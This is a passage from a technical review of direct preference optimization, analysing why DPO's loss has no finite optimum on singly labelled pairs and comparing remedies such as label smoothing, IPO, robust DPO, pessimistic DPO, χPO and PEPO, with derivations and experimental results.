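The two losses have different gradients. IPO's loss, written as (Δ − 1/2)², has slope 2Δ − 1, while the matching conservative loss has slope σ(Δ) − 0.62. Between a gap of zero and the shared optimum, IPO's slope is about eight times as steep, which a change of learning rate could offset. At a gap of 10, however, IPO's slope is 19 and the conservative one is 0.38. The conservative slope never exceeds 0.62 in size. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* counts a bounded slope as an advantage because, without a bound, a few pairs far from their targets can dominate training.

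The optima of conservative DPO and IPO can also differ when pairs share responses, but on D1 they are nearly the same. The adjacent gaps are 0.336 with conservative DPO at ε = 0.38 and 0.333 with IPO.

Conservative DPO with a fixed ε gives every pair labelled once the same target, as IPO does. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's target amplifies training on pairs whose true reward difference is below 1/2 and dampens it on pairs with a larger difference.

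### Choosing ε

The best shared target depends on how often annotators agree across the dataset. Suppose every pair is isolated, has one label, and gets the same gap Δ in favour of the chosen response. If a second annotator would agree with the first with probability A, the expected loss on the second annotator's label is

−A · log σ(Δ) − (1 − A) · log σ(−Δ).

Held-out loss is smallest when σ(Δ) equals the agreement rate A, so the best ε is the disagreement rate, 1 − A. The agreement rates of 65 and 87 per cent in the original DPO experiments would give an ε of 0.35 and 0.13, and a gap Δ of 0.62 and 1.90. IPO's implicit ε of 0.38 is close to the 0.35.

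Training with a poor choice of ε can be worse than not training at all. At 65 per cent agreement, ε = 0.1 gives an expected loss of 0.87 on a new label, compared with 0.69 for the untrained model and 0.65 at ε = 0.35. *ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies put the share of incorrect or ambiguous preferences at 20 to 40 per cent. If disagreement rates fall in the same range, the best gap is between 0.41 and 1.39, below the 2.20 that ε = 0.1 produces. Labelling a random sample of the pairs a second time is enough to estimate the disagreement rate.

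*DPO-PRO* allows for uncertainty about the preference probability, which is equivalent to penalizing overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. The effect of such a method on a single label depends on which probabilities it considers. If they range from 1 − ε to 1, the worst case for any positive gap is 1 − ε, which gives the conservative DPO loss.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Chowdhury and colleagues object that conservative DPO is biased. They assume the random-error model with a known ε. Averaged over the flipped labels, the conservative loss does not equal the DPO loss on the correct ones. Their alternative, robust DPO, does:

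[−(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) + ε · log σ(−Δ)]/(1 − 2ε).

Since −log σ(−Δ) is −log σ(Δ) + Δ, the loss on one label simplifies to

−log σ(Δ) − cΔ, with c = ε/(1 − 2ε).

To check the average, let Δ be the gap in favour of the response the annotator really chose. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded label is right and the loss is as given above. With probability ε, the recorded label is wrong and the loss is −log σ(Δ) + Δ + cΔ. The average is −log σ(Δ) + [ε − (1 − 2ε)c]Δ. The bracket is zero, so the average is −log σ(Δ).

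The cancellation needs many labels. On an isolated pair with one label, nothing cancels the term −cΔ, so the loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, −0.62 at a gap of 5 and −12.5 at a gap of 100. The slope of DPO's loss approaches zero as the gap grows, but the slope of robust DPO's loss never falls below c in size, so its gap grows in proportion to training time rather than to the logarithm of training time. Correcting for noise therefore makes the gap diverge faster on such a pair, whereas conservative DPO keeps the gap finite because of the bias that Chowdhury and colleagues object to.

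With repeated labels, robust DPO's best gap satisfies

σ(Δ) = (p̂ − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer the first response and 10 per cent of labels are flipped at random. Then 74 per cent of a large set of labels will favour that response, and the formula recovers the original 80 per cent. If the observed share reaches 1 − ε, there is no finite gap, just as in the random-error model.

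Chowdhury and colleagues prove that if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its features and the data cover those features well, the error in the policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), for d parameters, n labels and a flip rate of ε. Reaching the same error therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips, which is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The theorem assumes that the parameters are bounded, so it does not conflict with the divergence on one label. It guarantees little for isolated pairs that each have their own parameters, because d then grows as fast as n.

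The difference is easy to miss in practice because many developers use Hugging Face's open-source TRL library for preference training, and the *TRL documentation* describes a single setting, `label_smoothing`, for both losses. With a value of 0.1, an isolated pair labelled once has a best gap of 2.20 under one loss and no finite best gap under the other.

### Adding half a vote to each side

Conservative DPO softens a pair's labels by the same amount however many there are. A statistical prior (an assumption about p* made before seeing any labels) loses influence as labels accumulate. One simple version adds half a vote for each response, which makes the target

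(wins + 1/2)/(labels + 1).

If a response wins the pair's only label, the target is 0.75 and the gap is 1.10; if it wins all five of five labels, the target is 0.92 and the gap is 2.40. In Bayesian terms, this smoothing is a beta prior with both parameters equal to 1/2. It adds −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ) to the pair's total loss. This term rises without limit as the gap Δ grows in either direction, so the gap stays finite for any set of labels.

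| Labels for the first response | DPO | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | Smoothed counts | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | no finite gap | 2.20 | no finite gap | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 of 5 | no finite gap | 2.20 | no finite gap | 2.40 | 0.50 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 100 of 100 | no finite gap | 2.20 | no finite gap | 5.30 | 0.50 |

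When 80 of 100 labels favour the same response, smoothed counts give a gap close to the Bradley–Terry value of 1.39. Conservative DPO gives a gap of 1.05, which doesn't change as more labels are added in the same proportion. When all the labels agree, the gap under smoothed counts grows with the number of labels but stays finite for any finite number.

Adding half a vote to each side is a guess about how often annotators agree. For a single label, half a vote is the best choice if they agree 75 per cent of the time. If they agree 65 per cent of the time, the best choice is about 1.2 extra votes on each side, and at 87 per cent it is about 0.2.

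### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues soften the labels during training instead of fixing ε beforehand. They designed their method, iterative data smoothing, for RLHF's separate reward model. It starts from equal rewards and ordinary labels, then repeats two steps:

1. Update the rewards by gradient descent on the logistic loss, using the current labels.
2. Move each label a fixed fraction of the way towards the preference probability that the updated model predicts.

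In the language-model experiments, each new label is 0.3 times the old label plus 0.7 times the model's prediction. If a label starts at 1 and the model predicts 0.6 after the first round, the label becomes 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.72, which is the target for the next round of training.

The idea depends on all labels moving towards the predictions at the same rate, while the gap between two responses moves faster if the dataset compares them more often. For a frequent comparison, the gap reaches the value that fits the labels before the labels have changed much, but for a rare one, the labels drift towards 0.5 before the gap has moved far from zero. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons of one pair and a single comparison of another, the method would fit the first pair, and the second would have little effect.

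Zhu and colleagues analyse the process with two differential equations, one for the gap and one for the label. When every label on a pair agrees, the equations have a simple solution. The label falls in proportion to the rise in the gap, so it equals 1 − ρΔ, where ρ is the speed of the label updates divided by that of the reward updates. Both stop moving when the label meets the prediction, at

σ(Δ) = 1 − ρΔ.

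The gap stops at 3.36 if ρ is 0.01, at 1.63 if ρ is 0.1 and at 0.40 if ρ is 1, so iterative data smoothing prevents divergence on a single label. But if every pair is isolated and has one label, all pairs have the same ρ, and the step sizes set the same gap for all of them, much as ε does in conservative DPO.

According to Theorem 3.3 of Zhu and colleagues, the equations have only one resting point, with a gap of zero and a label of 0.5. This is true only if the labels on the pair disagree. Oddly, a pair with 80 of 100 labels in favour of one response will therefore first approach the correct gap and then slowly lose it if training continues, while a pair with unanimous labels keeps its gap. The second half of the theorem therefore covers a limited period, long enough for the gap to fit but too short for the labels to change much. Choosing when to stop requires further information, which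 their implementation gets from held-out labels by returning to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch.

### Averaging the two responses

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* starts from richer data. Each pair has a soft label p̂ between 0.5 and 1, which may be the share of several votes or the probability that an AI rater assigns to the better response. The method, GDPO, replaces the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average,

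π(y₁)^p̂ · π(y₂)^(1−p̂),

and that of the rejected response with the same expression with the weights exchanged. In the log-ratio gap, the two averages partly cancel, which leaves the loss

−log σ((2p̂ − 1)Δ).

At p̂ = 0.5, GDPO's loss is constant, so the pair has no influence on training. At p̂ = 1, it equals DPO's loss. Between these values, it still has no finite minimum. If eight of ten votes favor the first response, plain DPO would stop at a gap of 1.39, but GDPO keeps widening the gap because the votes only change how fast it grows.

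Split votes slow the growth of a pair's gap only at first. At a gap of zero, the slope for a pair with p̂ = 0.8 is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a unanimous pair. But the disputed pair's slope fades more slowly as the gap grows, and at a gap of 5 it is four times that of the unanimous pair. If both pairs are isolated and train continuously from zero, the disputed pair's gap overtakes the other's when both are about 2.5.

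The paper presents a finite stopping point as a drawback for generating text. In its example with 100 possible actions, the training data have two peaks, one in a low-reward region. Conservative DPO fits the preferences accurately, but its policy's most likely action is at the low-reward peak, whereas DPO and GDPO shift probability towards high rewards. However, the example computes each policy at a fixed regularization strength, as the data distribution times exp(r). With accurate rewards, lowering β would also move the policy towards the best action, without requiring an infinite gap.

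### Estimating which labels to trust

Other methods let ε vary between pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) argues that a margin that adapts to the model's reward gap acts like label smoothing, with a larger ε where the gap is small. On an isolated pair, the adaptive margin adds no information about annotators, since the gap comes from that pair's single label.

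*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses each annotator's identity to soften their labels. Each annotator has a reliability η, the chance that their label matches the preference they would have recorded without error. Training alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability w that each label is correct, given the current policy and the annotator's η. The second trains the policy with w as the soft label and resets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels.

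At the start, Δ is zero and w equals η, so with η = 0.9 the first round is conservative DPO with ε = 0.1. If the policy fully fits the soft label, the gap becomes 2.20. The policy now also favours the recorded choice, which raises w to 0.988. In general, the log-odds of w are Δ + log(η/(1 − η)), so each full round adds log(η/(1 − η)) to the gap of an isolated pair. With η fixed at 0.9, the gap grows without limit, from 2.20 to 4.39 to 6.59 and so on. If the annotator labelled only isolated pairs, updating η makes the gap grow faster. The policy agrees with all the labels, so the estimate of η rises and the gap doubles each round, from 2.20 to 4.39 to 8.79.

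Knowing who labelled a pair therefore helps only if something else can contradict that person, such as other annotators' labels on the same responses or patterns the model has learned from other pairs. Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers each annotator's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the policy already matches the true preference probabilities. In practice they take small gradient steps, so a short run may end while the soft labels are still well below 1.

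*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes flipping-aware DPO, which predicts labelling mistakes from the pair itself. A logistic regression uses the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards to estimate the chance that each pair's label is flipped. The loss is the same as in the random-error model, but with a separate ε for each pair. The method also assumes that mistakes follow a pattern across pairs, for example that annotators err more often on long responses.

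Estimating a flip probability ε for each pair can correct the direction of the gap but can't bound it, because under the random-error model the gap diverges when a pair has only one label. If the estimated ε is above 0.5, the gap goes to minus infinity, since the label is probably wrong. The paper proves that training on flipped labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones if the flip probabilities are accurate, but this result applies to the population loss, not the loss on a single label.

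## Fixes that add a reward model or a stronger penalty

RLHF normally fits its reward model to the same labels as DPO, with the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, so in theory that model should diverge wherever DPO does.

### Why RLHF may be more robust

Azar and colleagues attribute the difference to underfitting: regularization keeps the reward model's rewards finite, a protection that DPO lacks. A simple form of regularization is a Gaussian prior. Suppose a developer assumes, before seeing any labels, that the reward gap on a pair is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable gap after one label minimizes

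−log σ(Δ) + Δ²/2.

The slope is zero where Δ = σ(−Δ), which gives a gap of about 0.40 and an implied preference probability of 0.60. More labels weaken the prior's influence:

| Labels for the first response | Best gap without a prior | Best gap with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | no finite gap | 0.40 |
| 10 of 10 | no finite gap | 1.63 |
| 100 of 100 | no finite gap | 3.36 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
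| 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

With a finite gap, β controls the policy again. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, one label raises the preferred response's probability to 0.98 at β = 0.1, 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10.

The prior changes neither the choice model nor the label, so the Bradley–Terry model alone can't explain why DPO diverges and regularized RLHF does not. Adding (βh)²/2 to DPO's loss on the pair would produce the same gap of 0.40, so the second network isn't essential.

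A reward model that can set the reward gap freely also has no finite optimum without regularization. Such a model produced the infinite rewards in Zhu and colleagues' example of one rare comparison among many.

RLHF probably has other advantages besides underfitting. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty applies to all of them. In the earlier example, y₁ and y₂ have two contradictory labels, and a third response, y₃, is not in the data. If the reward model gives all three the same score, RLHF's best policy is the reference policy, whereas DPO's loss is just as low for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on y₃ as it is for the reference policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that when the true reward is sparse, RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to recover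 a useful reward model.

The Alignment Forum post *direct preference optimization in one minute* treats underfitting as a problem rather than a benefit. It describes DPO as a step towards finer control over models because DPO removes the possibility that the reward model underfits. This is reasonable if the labels are accurate and plentiful. But when each pair has only one label, fitting the labels more closely means assuming that every annotator would have made the same choice as the one who labelled the pair.

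### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model but not the reinforcement learning. They train a reward model r on the labels and then train the policy to reproduce its reward gaps, with the loss

E[(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βh)²].

On an isolated pair, the policy's reward gap ends up equal to the reward model's. This second stage needs no labels, so the pairs can come from anywhere. Developers can compute all the rewards once in advance, and the reward model can be larger than the policy.

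Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as the special case in which r is 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one. This gives a target log-ratio gap of 1/β, twice the target in Azar and colleagues' scaling. IPO therefore sets the same target for every singly labelled pair. A reward model can set a large gap when one answer contains an arithmetic error and a small one when the answers differ only in tone. It can even favour the response labelled as rejected if other comparisons support that ranking.

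Distilling a reward model into the policy gives a moderate target only if something moderates the reward model, such as a prior, early stopping or parameters that pool information from many pairs. One argument for distillation is that any real-valued reward model avoids DPO's degenerate optima, because its preference probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. But DPO's implicit reward gaps are also finite at every step of training, and an unregularized reward model's gaps keep growing in the same way.

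Their Theorem 1 states that if the pairs cover every possible response and the rewards are finite, the distilled policy is the best policy under the RLHF objective for r. They recommend the simplest procedure, reusing the labelled pairs, as a natural choice, but these pairs rarely cover every response. In the earlier example, with labels for a over b and c over d, distilling on those two pairs fixes two ratios and leaves the probability of the unseen response e undetermined. Adding the pairs (a, c) and (a, e) would fix the whole policy, but the reward for e would be an extrapolation, since no annotator judged e. Distillation can thus address the problem of labelling each pair once, but it addresses unseen responses only when developers add them to the pairs.

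Errors in the reward model also carry over to the policy, magnified by 1/β. If the true reward gap is 0.5 and the model's gap is 1.5, the log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 is 15 instead of 5, and the odds are wrong by a factor of about 22,000. More data may not fix this. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) finds that when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, RLHF has a constant additional error, while DPO's error still shrinks with more data if β is tuned accordingly.

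### Planning for the worst of several reward models

To protect against a wrong reward model, Fisch and colleagues use several and maximize the worst case:

min over i of {E_π[rᵢ] − E_π_ref[rᵢ]} − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Pessimism means preparing for the least favourable plausible reward. The second term compares the policy with the reference, so adding a constant to all of one model's rewards has no effect.

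With only two responses, the best policy matches the reward gap closest to zero within the range that the models span. If their gaps run from 0.5 to 3, the policy matches 0.5. If they run from −1 to 3, the models rank the responses differently, and the policy stays at the reference.

According to Theorem 2 in the paper, the best policy is always optimal for one of the individual reward models, the one whose policy is closest to the reference. For a finite list of models, this is true only if the list also contains their averages. Suppose one model gives two equally likely responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. The worst-case objective is highest at the reference policy, which is optimal for the average of the two models but not for either one.

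Pessimism relies on disagreement between the reward models. If they were all trained on the same label for an isolated pair and none is regularized, their reward gaps for that pair all grow without bound. Models trained on different subsets of the data are more likely to disagree about that pair, and about responses nobody compared. But the more varied the models are, the more often the policy stays at the reference.

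### Adding a forward KL penalty to DPO

Fisch and colleagues also propose pessimistic DPO, which needs no reward model and adds γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) to DPO's loss. This is the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies in the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The usual penalty averages over the responses that π produces, so a response with zero probability under π contributes nothing. The forward penalty averages over the reference policy's responses and goes to infinity if π gives any of them zero probability. DPO's loss can't fall below zero, so no reduction in it can offset an infinite penalty.

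Their Proposition 5 gives the finite optimum for one labelled pair:

h = log(α − 1)/β,

where α is the weight of DPO's loss relative to the penalty. The reward gap is therefore log(α − 1), the same as in conservative DPO with ε = 1/α. At α = 10 it is 2.20. The proof holds the probability of the preferred response fixed and estimates the penalty from the dataset's own responses.

The forward penalty also controls responses that nobody compared, which conservative DPO does not. In the example with five responses, with a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the penalized loss has a single minimum, where a and c have probability 0.385 each, b and d have 0.015 each, and e keeps its original 0.20. Minimizing DPO's loss alone could put almost all the probability on e. Pessimistic DPO thus addresses both single labels and unseen responses, if developers compute the penalty on responses that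 represent the reference policy.

Pessimistic DPO also handles consistent labels better than IPO does. Given only the labels a over b and b over c, IPO sets the gap between a and c at 1/β. Adding a label for a over c should increase confidence in that order, but it shrinks IPO's gap to 2/(3β). Fisch and colleagues solved this three-response problem for both methods and found that the extra label made no perceptible difference to pessimistic DPO.

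### χ²-preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization. Their argument is about coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses a policy may produce. If annotators compare responses drawn from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

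C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and 100 for a policy that always gives a response to which the reference assigns probability 0.01. A high coefficient means that the policy relies on responses the data contain little information about.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the reference policy equals (C − 1)/2, so a penalty on it directly discourages poor coverage. KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio and grows much more slowly. Suppose a policy moves half its probability onto a response that the reference produces once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence is 2.8 and the χ² divergence is 125. If the estimated reward for that response is too high by 1, the move appears to gain 0.5. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty of 0.28 is too small to cancel that gain, but the χ² penalty of 12.5 is more than enough.

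A larger β would strengthen the KL penalty, but it would also keep the policy close to the reference model where the rewards are accurate. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which DPO's error shrinks only as 1/log n in the number of labels n, for any β, while their method achieves 1/√n. At these rates, halving the error from its level at 1,000 labels would take about a million labels with DPO and 4,000 with their method.

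Their method, χPO, replaces log z in DPO's loss with

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y).

The derivation follows DPO's but uses both a χ² and a KL penalty. The normalizing term still cancels, and the method keeps the Bradley–Terry likelihood. It also clips the reward gap, β[φ(z_w) − φ(z_l)], to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the largest possible true reward.

Clipping removes the incentive to keep widening the gap, because the loss is flat once the gap reaches 2R. The new function alone does not make the gap finite on a single label. As the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, log z_l still goes to minus infinity, as in the f-DPO losses that Hu and colleagues analysed.

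φ helps by limiting how probable rare and unseen responses can become. The analysis assumes that the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by at most V. Under φ, no response can then become more than 1 + V/β times as probable as under the reference, which is 21 times at V = 2 and β = 0.1. A response with a reference probability of 0.0001 can therefore reach at most 0.0021. DPO's logarithm would allow a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million, so the same limit on rewards would not restrain such a response.

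The main theorem bounds how much worse the learned policy is than any comparison policy π*, by an amount proportional to √(C(π*)/n). Only the coverage of π* counts. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coverage of any policy the model could represent. The theorem assumes that:

- annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, which excludes a true preference of 1;
- both responses in each pair come from the reference policy;
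- the model can represent the best policy under the new penalty;
- developers choose β to suit C(π*), or else accept a bound with C(π*) squared.

χPO's guarantee doesn't require a second label for any pair, but its bound grows with the size of the policy class, so it guarantees little for isolated pairs with their own parameters. χPO mainly addresses poor coverage. Its guarantee requires the Bradley–Terry assumption, since Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

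They also show that DPO with an added supervised term can fail to achieve the guarantee unless the policy class contains every mixture of two of its policies, a condition language models do not satisfy. They include pessimistic DPO in this group. Pessimistic DPO still has a finite optimum, but that optimum may not be a good policy.

On the Reddit summarization task, they compared win rates at the end of training over three random seeds:

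| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate, % | DPO win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is large when the penalty is weak or training is long, though its performance also declined over four passes at β = 0.05.

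### When nobody knows where the responses came from

Many datasets violate the assumption that responses come from the reference policy. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization) for this case.

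PEPO splits the labelled pairs into L separate subsets and trains one DPO-style policy on each. Apart from a scaling factor for each policy and prompt, the final probability of a response is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it. If three policies give an unseen response probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.02, PEPO uses only the 0.02. Taking the lowest probability doesn't remove the error if all three policies overrate the response.

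PEPO's ensemble does little to prevent overfitting to a single label. An isolated pair falls into one subset, so only one policy learns from it. If that policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 while the others stay at 0.5 each, the lowest probabilities for the two responses are 0.5 and 0.01, which become 0.98 and 0.02 after renormalizing. PEPO also shifts the argument of the logistic function by λ, but a fixed shift cannot create a finite optimum, and the formula for λ in the proof gives an infinite shift when all the labels on a pair agree. In the analysis, a cap of 2R keeps the gaps finite, as in χPO.

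PEPO's guarantee depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy, and it holds regardless of how the responses were generated. But it applies only to a tabular setting, with finite lists of prompts and responses and no shared parameters. The squared error bound is proportional to the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, divided by the number of labels. With one label per prompt, this ratio is at least 4, and the bound is too large to be useful. PEPO therefore addresses the problem of unseen responses, but its theory assumes repeated comparisons.

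In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once L was large enough. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates at each method's best epoch were 76.1 per cent for PEPO, 70.7 for χPO and 69.7 for DPO with a supervised term. With Mistral-7B, they were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4. The experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token. PEPO must run all L policies to generate text, and it does not produce a single model that developers could train further.

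### Using held-out labels to set the target

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, base their pessimism on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build sets of outcomes that contain the true one at a chosen rate. For pairs, the method has four steps:

1. Train a pilot policy with DPO on some of the labelled pairs.
2. On other labelled pairs, find a probability threshold such that the pilot gives all but about a share γ of the actual labels at least that probability.
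3. For each pair in a new, unlabelled collection, keep the outcomes that meet the threshold. The resulting set may contain one outcome, both or neither.
4. Train the final policy for the worst case among the Bradley–Terry reward gaps compatible with each set.

If the set contains only a win for the first response, the compatible gaps are those that give this outcome a probability of at least 1 − ε. Here ε is γ/α, and α is the error rate that developers accept for the reward gaps. For positive gaps, the worst-case loss is

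−log σ(Δ) + εΔ,

which is exactly the loss of conservative DPO and has the same best gap if ε is below 0.5. If the set contains both outcomes or neither, the best gap is zero.

The method addresses single labels directly, and it needs only one label per held-out pair to detect an overconfident pilot. Suppose the pilot gives one response in every pair a probability of 0.999, but that response matches the held-out label only 80 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.1, the threshold must fall to 0.001 to include enough of the labels. Every set then contains both outcomes, and the final policy's best gap is zero for every pair.

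The settings matter a good deal. The main experiments used α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20, which gives ε = 0.67. For pairs, that would put the best gap at zero even when the set contains a single outcome, but those experiments used rankings of six responses, for which the simple formula doesn't hold. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way ranked 66.6 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, against 66.5 per cent for plain DPO.

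The unlabelled pairs can include responses that no annotator judged, but the pilot's prediction then replaces the label, and the loss still doesn't constrain responses that appear in no pair. The performance guarantee assumes a correct Bradley–Terry model, bounded reward gaps and a finite coefficient that serves as a coverage condition. Liu and colleagues prove that a bias can remain however many unlabelled pairs they add. With ε = 0.1, for example, two pairs with true preference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.99 both get a target of 0.9 if each set contains only the likelier outcome.

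## How far the theory explains overfitting in language models

When a pair is labelled only once, DPO's loss has no finite optimum, but every training run ends with a finite gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. How much the lack of a finite optimum matters in practice therefore depends on how fast the gap grows and when training stops.

### How fast the gap grows

Take an isolated pair with one label, and a policy with a separate logit for each response. Under continuous gradient descent, the limit of very small steps, the reward gap Δ grows in proportion to the slope of the loss:

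dΔ/dt = κ · σ(−Δ) = κ/(1 + e^Δ).

At learning rate η, the constant κ is 2ηβ². One factor of β comes from the slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap h, the other from Δ = βh, and the 2 from the fact that both logits move. Multiplying by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from Δ = 0 gives

e^Δ + Δ − 1 = κt.

The gap reaches 1 when κt is 2.7, 5 when it is 152, and 10 when it is 22,035. Getting to 10 takes about 145 times as long as getting to 5, and from then on the gap is close to log(κt). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that this logarithmic growth holds in general for logistic regression on separable data. DPO reduces to that case when the policy is linear in its features.

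The policy can change a lot even when the reward gap grows slowly. Late in training, doubling the training time adds log 2, or 0.69, to Δ and so adds 0.69/β to the log-ratio gap. At β = 1 this doubles the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 1,024.

β also affects the speed. Fisch and colleagues write that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change the destination. In the two-logit policy, its effect on h reverses during training:

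| Training time × learning rate | Log-ratio gap h at β = 0.1 | Log-ratio gap h at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 9.9 |

The smaller β moves the policy less in a short run, because its gradients are smaller, but much further in a long run. Adam rescales its steps, which removes much of the early difference and can widen the gap faster than the formula predicts.

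Under the same dynamics, IPO's gap is ½(1 − e^(−2κt)), which comes within 1 per cent of its target of 0.5 when κt is 2.3. DPO's gap is only 0.88 at that point. The two losses therefore produce similar policies in a short enough run, and DPO's lack of a finite optimum matters only in longer ones.

### Early stopping and shared parameters

If all pairs are isolated and their gaps grow at the same rate, stopping at a fixed time gives them all the same gap, as label smoothing does. Stopping when κt is 4.4 leaves every gap at 1.39, the optimum of conservative DPO with ε = 0.2. This gap is correct for a pair with a true preference probability p* of 0.8 whose label favours the better response. Training should have stopped at κt = 0.9 for a pair with p* = 0.6 and at κt = 103 for one with p* = 0.99, so no single stopping time suits all three.

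Stopping early also limits how far a language model's parameters can move. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) treats early stopping as a constraint on the policies that training can reach. With gradient descent, the constraint is roughly a maximum distance from the initial parameters. This keeps gaps finite without changing the labels or the loss.

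Shared parameters can also have the opposite effect. Suppose there are 30,000 pairs, and a step on any one of them widens each of the other gaps by 1 per cent as much as its own. If all the gaps start at zero, each grows about 301 times as fast as it would alone, because steps on the other 29,999 pairs also widen it. A gap can therefore become large even if training uses that pair only once. Conflicting labels can stop this growth by pushing the shared parameters in opposite directions, but the model may then fit whatever distinguishes one pair from another.

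### Logistic and squared losses on the same labels

Training can take a language model far enough for the difference between the losses to matter. Agarwal and colleagues trained T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts from human preference labels. They compared DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss, written as (βh − 1)², running 20,000 steps of 32 pairs for each loss. They added a small KL penalty, with weight 0.005, throughout. Gemini 1.0 Ultra then compared the resulting summaries with those of the reference policy.

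Both losses improved the summaries at about the same rate at first. The win rate peaked at 2,000 steps and then collapsed with the logistic loss, but stayed fairly stable to the end with the squared loss. In the last batch, the average log-ratio gap was 73.2 for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss.

The logistic loss did best at β = 0.1. At that setting, a log-ratio gap of 73.2 gives a reward gap of 7.3, which implies a preference probability of 0.9993. The loss on a pair with that gap is below 0.001, so training had come close to the limit that the algebra predicts. If a second annotator would agree with the first 80 per cent of the time, the expected loss on the second label would be about 1.5, roughly twice the untrained model's loss.

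Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature, or how sharply a loss bends around its minimum. When a loss is nearly flat, policies with almost the same loss can be far apart. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, while the curvature of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.00066 at a gap of 7.3. Their main theorem bounds the distance between the learned policy and the ideal one, and this bound grows as the curvature falls.

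This result supports the view that the shape of the loss matters. It does not show that the Bradley–Terry model misdescribes people, since Agarwal and colleagues consider the choice model behind the squared loss less realistic than Bradley–Terry. It also does not rule out single labels as a contributing cause, because both runs used the same labels.

Tuning could explain part of the difference:

- **Training length.** Stopping the logistic run at 2,000 steps, a tenth of the way through, would have avoided the collapse.
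- **Learning rate.** The peak came just as the learning rate finished rising to its full value, and the experiment used only one learning-rate schedule. A lower rate might have delayed or softened the collapse.
- **β.** The search covered only 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and the logistic loss did best at the lowest of these, so a value outside the range might have done better.

The experiment also changed both the optimal gap and the shape of the loss. A run of conservative DPO with the same target gap as the squared loss would have separated their effects. The paper shows the squared-loss result at β = 0.5, where the target log-ratio gap is 2, but the reported average is more than twice that.

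### When the preferred response becomes less probable

In the same experiment, the logistic loss sharply reduced the probability of both responses in the training pairs. The probability of the rejected response fell faster, so the gap between the two kept widening. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the fall in probability caused the collapse in quality. The squared loss also reduced both probabilities, but by much less.

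Fisch and colleagues analysed this effect in 2024 with a bag-of-words policy, which gives each token one probability regardless of its position or context. Training on a pair raises the probability of tokens that appear more often in the preferred response and lowers the probability of those that appear more often in the rejected one. Tokens that both responses share then lose probability to those that became more likely.

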